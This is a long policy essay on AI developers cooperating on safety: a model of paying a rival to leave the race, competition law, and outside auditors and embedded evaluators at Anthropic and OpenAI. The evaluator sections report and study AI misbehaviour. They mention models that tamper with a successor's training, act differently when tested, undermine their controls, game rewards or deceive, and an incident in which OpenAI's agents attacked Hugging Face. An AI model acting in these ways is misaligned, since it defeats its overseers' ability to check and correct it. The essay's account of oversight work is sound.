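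In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need an exemption from competition law to do so, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He did not say that this work included testing one another's models.

Government institutes can run similar tests without competing for the developer's customers. In December 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1, done before its release. o1 solved 45 percent of the American institute's 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model. But it solved 36 percent of the British institute's apprentice-level hacking challenges, compared with 46 percent for the best earlier model. Either result alone would have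 given a misleading impression of whether o1 was better at hacking than earlier models. OpenAI later named both institutes as bodies that could help standardise tests between companies.

### Pooled funds and a CERN for AI

Companies can also pay others to do the research. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund supports independent work on reducing the risks of frontier models. It began in 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists, a small sum compared with the companies' valuations. Contributors risk only money, but they learn little about their rivals. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that companies that work together directly can make binding commitments and exchange expertise hands-on. It suggests that they could also share compute, so that hardware shortages don't displace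 safety work and smaller developers can take part.

Some proposals would put compute and researchers in one place. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in the 1950s. Its members together pay for machines that few of them would build alone. Each member contributes according to the size of its economy and has one vote on the council, and the laboratory makes its results public.

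The proposals differ over what would happen to the existing companies. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho and colleagues, including Brundage and Hadfield from the 2019 paper, describe an "AI Safety Project" that would work alongside the companies and give safety researchers large amounts of compute and access to the companies' advanced models. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a laboratory that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban such work everywhere else.

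A serious objection to the second proposal is that it concentrates power. Whoever controlled the only advanced AI laboratory, whether its staff, its host country or a bloc of members, could gain an enormous advantage over everyone else. Voting rules might restrain the members, but they would do less to stop an insider from stealing a model or the host from seizing the building. The safety project avoids most of this danger by leaving the companies in place, but that also means it does not end the race. It could even weaken safety inside the companies by hiring away their safety researchers, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge.

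A laboratory that answers to many governments may also be slow. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beam circulated in 2008. An AI laboratory could rent data centres instead of digging a tunnel, so the delay could be much shorter. But its members would still have to agree on who may use which models, and companies replace their models within months.

The last objection is that a shared laboratory could accelerate the technology it was meant to make safe. Bucknall and colleagues pointed out that a cluster built for safety research can also train other systems, and that a well-funded public laboratory could become another competitor. Publishing everything, as CERN does, would spread any advance to careless developers. The laboratory could keep dangerous results secret, but outsiders would then find it harder to check its work. A narrow safety project using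 borrowed models seems more practical, provided that companies will lend them. They may be unwilling, given that they failed in 2026 to agree on tests of models already on sale.

### Paying a rival to leave the race

Rivals could also reduce the danger if some of them agreed to stop racing. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a deal between two states in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard stops its own research. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power.

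In the model, each side builds up a stock of AI discoveries. In every period, a side can give up 1 unit of payoff to do research, which in one example that Stafford and Trager plotted gives it a 40 percent chance of a discovery. Each discovery at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of producing transformative AI, which ends the race. From then on, the winner gains 1 unit per period and the loser loses 4. Each side's research can also cause accidents, which reduce each side's payoff by an average of 0.25 units per period.

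An ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period to the leader if only the leader has it, and 0.45 per period to each side if both have it. Under the deal, the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so its lead stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both race from then on.

The laggard gains new knowledge at the same average rate as if it were doing research, without paying for any. The expected harm from accidents falls from 0.5 to 0.25 per period, because only one side is experimenting. In return, the laggard gives up its chance of winning. The leader gives up half the value of each discovery it shares, but no longer risks losing.

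Whether both accept depends on how far apart they are. In the example, a laggard one discovery behind refuses, because it still has a good chance of overtaking the leader. When the gap is two, both accept. When it is three or more, the leader refuses, because it will probably win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It applies when the stakes of transformative AI are high and ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will drop out or accept a deal. If they are worth too much, no deal is possible, whatever the size of the gap between the competitors.

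Sharing technology would be more reliable than paying money because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. If the leader paid in money, it would have no reason to keep paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to threaten to catch up. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. A single large payment wouldn't help either, because without a court to enforce the contract, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Stafford and Trager found that deals can still work when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

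The nuclear example gives the idea limited support. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, but protection by nuclear-armed allies also helps explain this, and critics think civilian assistance has helped spread weapons technology. That worry is stronger in AI, because the discoveries that the leader shares in the model are earlier steps towards transformative AI. A laggard that broke the deal would therefore start from a better position than before. For companies, paying a competitor to leave a market may also be illegal.

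### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

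The promise was still in the charter when Felstead quoted it in 2025, but it has had little visible effect on the race. In September 2026, OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on safety while still competing with both and preparing to list its shares. This does not necessarily break the promise, because the charter lets OpenAI judge whether a rival is safety-conscious and close enough to success, but that discretion also makes the promise hard for a rival to rely on.

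OpenAI's commitment may have another weakness. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard receives technology and can return to the race if the leader cheats. OpenAI's charter guarantees it nothing in return, and once its researchers and compute had gone to help another company, it would struggle to start again. The charter's trigger also depends on how close the leader is to success, whereas what matters to the laggard in the model is how far behind it is. If OpenAI were only slightly behind when a rival neared AGI, it would be expected to stop when it had the most to gain by continuing. OpenAI would have to care more about a safe outcome than about winning. That is the priority stated in the charter, but investors in a listed company may not accept it.

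### Does safety research also speed up capability?

The most general objection to joint safety research is that it can make AI more powerful as well as safer. The best-known example came from a collaboration between competitors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed how to train an AI on human judgements. People watched pairs of short clips of the AI's behaviour and picked the better one. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the AI learned to act in ways this model rated highly. With about 900 judgements, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. The researchers wanted AI to pursue goals that are hard to write down, but OpenAI later used the same method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success intensified the AI race.

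The same concern applies to the 2025 cross-evaluation on a smaller scale. Reasoning models tended to do best in the tests, and OpenAI took this as support for further research into reasoning, which also makes models more capable.

Christiano has replied that the 2017 work probably sped up AI only modestly, because others would have found ways to make language models useful. He has also said that later safety research needed the method as a foundation. This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the paper.

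A better answer is to choose joint projects carefully. If a piece of safety research also improves products, each company already has a reason to pay for it, and a joint project adds little. Joint funding matters most for work that no company can sell, such as ways to check a rival's claims. Bucknall and colleagues thought this kind of research was among the least likely to advance capabilities.

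Research that speeds up AI can still be worthwhile if it speeds up safety more. Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months away and the means to control it are 30 months away, leaving a gap of six months. A joint project that brings the capability forward by one month and the controls by six cuts the gap to one month. If it instead brings the capability forward by four months and the controls by two, the gap widens to eight months. People who disagree about joint research often differ on which of these cases is typical, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate, before the work begins, how far a project will bring forward either the capability or the controls.

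## Competition law and agreements between AI developers

Competition law, known in the United States as antitrust law, stops rivals from agreeing to compete less. Some safety agreements would require AI developers to compete less. If three companies agree to hold back their next models for six months, customers wait longer for better products, and none of the three has to fear that another will pull ahead. A cartel could sign the same agreement just to save money on research.

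### How US law treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Agreements between rivals to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output are normally illegal per se, which means that once a plaintiff proves the agreement exists, the court will not consider whether it did any good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

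An agreement that is illegal per se remains illegal even if the parties have good motives. Felstead, a lawyer who studies AI risk, points out that two AI companies would still be fixing prices if they agreed not to undercut each other so that both could afford safety research.

Even the rule of reason leaves little room for arguments about safety. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that pressure to cut prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because, under the rule of reason, courts consider whether an agreement helps competition, not whether competition is good. AI companies would be making much the same argument if they defended an agreement to slow development by saying that competition causes a race to the bottom.

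They would have a better chance if they could show that their product depends on cooperation. Rival sports teams, for example, must agree on rules to have a match to sell. In 1984 the Supreme Court therefore applied the rule of reason to American college football's television rules, but it still struck them down.

The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce US antitrust law, and the DOJ can bring criminal charges. State attorneys-general can also sue, as can customers and competitors, who can normally recover three times their losses. A sympathetic federal administration therefore can't remove all the risk.

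### Four kinds of agreement

Telling a rival about a vulnerability, such as a new jailbreak, carries little antitrust risk. Felstead thinks that sharing safety incidents and testing each other's models are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most such work under the rule of reason. The danger is that companies may also reveal release dates and pricing plans, which can help rivals coordinate without a formal agreement. A company with access to a rival's unreleased model may be able to infer these plans without being told.

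A shared safety test also carries fairly little legal risk, unless the companies design it to keep competitors out. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with people they had recruited to vote against plastic conduit, and they lost the lawsuit that followed. A test that only the richest AI companies could afford to run might attract a similar complaint. The risk also rises if the companies promise not to release any model that fails, because that is an agreement to limit output.

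Delaying a release together is much more dangerous. Felstead examines a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers pause work when a model shows dangerous capabilities and resume once they have adequate safeguards. The legal risk depends on who decides to pause:

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
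| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause if any member's model fails a test | High, because a court may treat it as illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure anywhere | Still substantial, but independent tests give the companies an argument for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulator orders the pause | None for obeying the order |

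It can be hard to tell an independent decision from an agreement. Companies may lawfully copy a rival's pause, but a court can infer a secret agreement from their meetings and messages. In September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei called for the industry to pace development, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. The lawsuit claims that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

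OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival that nears AGI and start assisting it has a similar problem. OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but Felstead points out that the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance. The two companies could then have an agreement that limits output.

An agreement to limit research spending could restrict competition even if the companies kept selling everything they already have, because they also compete by developing new products. In 1969 the DOJ sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control devices, and the carmakers settled. Unlike the carmakers, AI companies would be slowing down to protect the public, but that difference would not help them if a court treated the limit as illegal per se.

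Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, suggests treating limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. A developer that used less compute for research could use more to serve customers, who would get more use of today's models but wait longer for better ones. Gan's model leaves out prices and demand, so it cannot show whether customers would be better off overall. Gan does not claim that the model proves an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

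### The European position

EU law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but it allows a broader defence. Under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, companies can defend an agreement by proving that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions and does not eliminate competition.

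A 2023 regulation automatically exempts some joint research, on the reasoning that partners with complementary skills or assets are likely to make more progress together. Competitors qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent, and agreements that limit output are not covered. Competitors above that share can still cooperate, but they have to assess their own agreements and defend them if challenged.

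In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to the three companies' work on a standard filler neck for the exhaust-cleaning fluid. By analogy, AI developers in Europe would face less legal risk if they agreed on a common test than if they agreed to limit their research.

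Felstead notes that the EU AI Act can also raise safety standards without any agreement between companies. The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk to evaluate the model and reduce the risks.

### Four ways to protect safety agreements

Felstead's proposals differ in whom they bind and which agreements they cover:

| Option | What it protects | What it leaves open |
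|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Joint work that the DOJ and FTC say they will allow or judge under the rule of reason | Private lawsuits; a change of policy |
| Business review letter | One specific plan that the DOJ says it does not intend to challenge | Private lawsuits; the DOJ may refuse to give a view or change its mind |
| Registration under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) | Joint research and testing, with lower damages if the companies lose in court | Limits on output; divided markets; unnecessary exchanges of commercial information |
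| Statutory safe harbour | Sharing information or assistance to reduce a risk from frontier models | Anything done for another purpose; probably joint pauses |

The DOJ and FTC had general guidance on collaboration between competitors from 2000 until December 2024, when they withdrew it, saying it relied on outdated policy statements and had not kept up with the law. The guidance included "safety zones" for agreements that the agencies presumed lawful. A research project qualified if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. In March 2026 a White House official, Ryan Baasch, counted at least five frontier AI developers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If there were exactly five, a project between two of them would have qualified, but one between three would not.

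In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) called for updated guidelines with an explicit safe harbour for AI safety research. He thought the FTC might be receptive because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether safety cooperation needed clearer guidance.

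The NCRPA already covers much of what safety researchers want to do together, including experiments, testing and exchanging research data. Courts must judge this work under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the DOJ and FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses, rather than three times that amount. The partners may also recover their legal fees if they win.

However, the protection applies to people making or carrying out a contract, so it may not cover informal cooperation. The Act also excludes most agreements that restrict the partners' sales or their other research. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review.

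A safe harbour would give developers more legal certainty. Felstead would model it on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law. In 2025 the Law Reform Institute drafted a similar bill for AI. It would protect "information or assistance" meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from frontier models, but those terms do not clearly cover an agreement to delay a release.

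In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, also argues that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

### The campaign for an exemption and the White House accord

In September 2026, OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would break antitrust law, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*. Senators tried that month to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defense bill, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. AI companies also asked federal regulators for a broad exemption, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

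The DOJ had sounded more open in April. Its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he would consider "creative solutions" for AI, though his department still had to crack down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

At the end of September, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and promised to meet regularly to set standards. According to Gan, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in a client alert that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Discussing how to run an audit should carry little risk, but rivals could also use the meetings to discuss release dates or research budgets.

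The President's signature does not protect the companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a scheme to prop up prices by showing that government officials knew of it and tacitly approved. The NCRPA may not help much either, because it covers organisations that develop standards through an open and balanced process with a right of appeal, but not the companies that take part in them. Felstead mentions another possibility, the Defense Production Act, which lets the President arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims.

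*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the accord's follow-up may include a self-regulatory body for AI safety and security standards, which the Director of National Intelligence may allow industry leaders to set up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already planning a body, reportedly modelled on the stockbrokers' regulator FINRA. FINRA operates under an Act of Congress and the supervision of a federal agency, so permission from an official would be a weaker legal basis.

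### Would an exemption shelter the leading companies?

Critics of an exemption think it would mainly help the companies asking for it. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes Ferguson as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek both new regulation and antitrust exemptions. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name a company. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, but also describes how companies could hold safety talks in the meantime.

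It is reasonable to suspect that a safety agreement between AI companies could be a cartel. If the leading companies all slow down equally, each keeps its place and saves the cost of trying to overtake the others. In the payoff table, both a safety agreement and a cartel make mutual cooperation more profitable, so we can't tell which one a deal is from the companies' enthusiasm for it. Baasch called it "a blessing" that AI developers keep leapfrogging one another, and a joint slowdown would reduce that competition.

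Supporters reply that Congress could write a narrow exemption. Felstead's proposed exception would cover only specific dangers and expire. The Law Reform Institute's draft would let the DOJ and FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct even where the exemption applied. These safeguards suit sharing vulnerabilities better than they suit a long slowdown. An agency can check whether a company shared a jailbreak, but it would need its own view of the danger to judge whether a six-month delay was longer than safety required.

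Congress could avoid the need for an antitrust exemption by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Established companies could still lobby for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

### Has antitrust law stopped any safety work?

There is no well-documented case of AI developers abandoning a safety project because of antitrust law. In 2025 Felstead wrote that fear of legal and reputational harm was keeping companies from working together closely, but he did not name a project they had dropped. In 2026 he suggested that the same fear might explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models. The two companies also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models from a rival.

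Anthropic told a US government agency in 2024 that clearer rules would help developers determine whether and how they could collaborate on safety standards. This is evidence of uncertainty, but weaker evidence that the uncertainty changed what companies did. When Felstead wrote in 2025, no AI developer had asked the DOJ for a business review of a safety project. He thought they might fear an inconclusive answer. Companies that badly wanted to cooperate might still have asked.

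The Frontier Model Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement, and OpenAI has said that it needs no antitrust exemption for its safety work with Anthropic and Google. Antitrust law is more likely to block an agreement to slow development jointly, which is what OpenAI asked Congress about. But nobody has shown that the companies had settled on terms for a slowdown and were waiting only for permission.

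## Outside auditors and evaluators inside AI companies

A company can let outsiders check its safety work without making an agreement with its rivals, so competition law is less of an obstacle to outside oversight than to a joint slowdown. Askell and colleagues hoped that this oversight would help companies trust one another. For example, if a company says it tests every model before its own staff use it, its rivals cannot confirm this themselves, but an outsider who has read the test records can do so without sharing them.

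A third-party auditor checks a developer's safety claims and practices using non-public information. An embedded evaluator does this from inside the company, with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei promised to bring embedded evaluators into Anthropic and called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments".

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), contains the most detailed plan for such checks. Brundage also co-wrote the 2019 paper. Several of his new co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and would have more work if the plan succeeded.

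### One audit from start to finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI builds its successors quickly enough, safety work may not keep up. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and occupied roughly 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

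They also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August, so they could compare the company's public and internal statements, which they could not have done by testing a model. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

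METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

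METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The company can reply before publication. This helps auditors correct mistakes, but it also gives the company a chance to put pressure on them. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that, after feedback from Anthropic on another METR review, published in October, they made small changes to wording and method but did not change any conclusions.

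On 5 November, METR published its findings on acceleration in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to give its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

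Audit findings go out of date. METR published its review of the July models sixteen weeks after the date it concerned. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when one of them stops being true, for example because the company has released a new model or had a serious incident. METR had already updated one review by hand in May 2026, while Anthropic was revising its February risk report. METR (2026) published both the original review and the updated one, and promised another if Anthropic made further important changes. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR drew on five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

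### Why testing a released model is not enough

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, the tests covered long autonomous tasks, scheming, hacking and help with laboratory work, among other things. These tests show what one model can do under test conditions, but they do not reveal every way a company can be dangerous.

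Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, sets out three problems with external testing in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Companies use models internally long before releasing them, and a misaligned model could do serious harm in that time, perhaps by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

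Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an audit can be right about a system and still give the wrong impression of the company:

| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Auditing only the best-behaved system | The main product is well controlled, but an internal research model has wider permissions and weaker safeguards |
| Relying on an old result | After the audit, the company connects the model to a new tool or relaxes a filter |
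| Assuming that safe parts make a safe whole | A model refuses harmful requests in a chat but assists with harm when it works as an agent using several tools |
| Checking only the public interface | The product is secure, but the servers holding the model weights are not, so a thief can run the model without its safeguards |

They therefore want auditors to examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of how a company used its chips could reveal a training run that the company had not mentioned. Interviews could show that staff routinely skip a written procedure. An auditor who knows who wrote a document, and under what pressure, can also better judge how far to trust it.

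### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits that find nothing wrong can justify very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear. Auditors take much of what the company says on trust at low levels and check it themselves at high levels.

The levels also differ in how much of a model auditors can see. With black-box access, they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about its inner workings, and white-box access lets them see everything, including the weights.

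| Level | Time and access | What auditors assume | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box tests of one system, some documents and interviews | The company's statements are largely true | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
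| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, compute records, safety documents, interviews across departments | The parts they sample are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring or the chips; collusion between several parties |
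| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tests of the hardware itself | Nobody has an evasion method that the system's designers don't know about | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways to cheat |

Suppose a company secretly trains a powerful model without its usual safeguards. An AAL-1 auditor tests the model the company has provided and learns nothing about the secret one. An AAL-2 auditor may notice something odd in the compute records but cannot reliably tell whether they are complete. An AAL-3 auditor compares the company's total computing with the training runs it has declared, so a large secret run should leave a gap. If the company has also falsified the accounting system, catching the secret run would require an AAL-4 audit, with tamper-evident logs and physical inspections.

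In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They thought large investments might make AAL-3 ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but they were unsure of both dates. AAL-4 could be used to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

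METR's work at Anthropic most resembles AAL-2, since it lasted for months and drew on interviews and internal records. But it focused on one question, while a full AAL-2 audit would cover the company's safety practices more broadly. Even a full audit assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditors, so it could reassure a rival that fears carelessness but would do little to reassure one that fears deliberate cheating.

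### METR at Anthropic and the four assessors at OpenAI

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It had also signed the White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic uses other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

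OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own project and terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports many of the terms of Anthropic's arrangement with METR.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | The assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
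| People | Six | Six from Apollo Research; OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends |
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research; six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records, depending on the project |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within preset categories, and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information |
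| Delay | METR published its first findings a week after finishing work | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Veto | None | None over whole reports, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic's terms for evaluators have improved. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under an earlier agreement that let the company veto their whole review, although the company redacted nothing. For the November assessment, however, METR described the right to redact as covering any non-public information, which is broader than a list of preset categories suggests.

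In one of OpenAI's four projects, Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will examine training, tests and internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed scope, and also plans to test the monitoring systems. Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and models that game their rewards. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

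In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

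Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI restrict its contact with staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. If an approved engineer mentions that a safety monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo Research can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team finds independent evidence, such as a log. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These rules protect OpenAI against gossip and mistakes, but may discourage employees from raising concerns, because the company may hear about them.

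The ban on publishing results about internal models is more serious. Apollo Research's case for embedded evaluation depends heavily on the danger from models that the public never sees. Transluce can examine at least one such model, but the public will read only about released ones. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the research teams will see them.

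OpenAI's programme is too new to show what these terms will mean in practice. Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, and Apollo Research plans to publish two reports from its four months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the widest exercise so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, so it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. Comparison is easier when one exercise covers four rivals than when four separate projects each study the same company.

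### What the law requires

The law rarely requires a developer to let in outside evaluators. The EU comes closest:

| Law | Outside assessment | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts; the Act's code of practice calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions | Developers report their evaluations and serious incidents to regulators |
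| California's SB-53 | Not required | Large developers publish safety frameworks and say how far they used outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not required | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents |
| US federal law | No general requirement | No general requirement specific to frontier models |

The EU AI Act lets developers carry out its required evaluations themselves. Companies can also sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Under the code, signatories should bring in qualified independent evaluators unless a new model is at least as safe as a comparable one, or they have searched for evaluators and found none suitable. The shortage of auditors could therefore excuse some signatories from outside evaluation.

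In California, a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply with SB-53's provision on them by saying so. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Brundage and colleagues judged that the EU code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while the laws in California and New York fully cover only information security.

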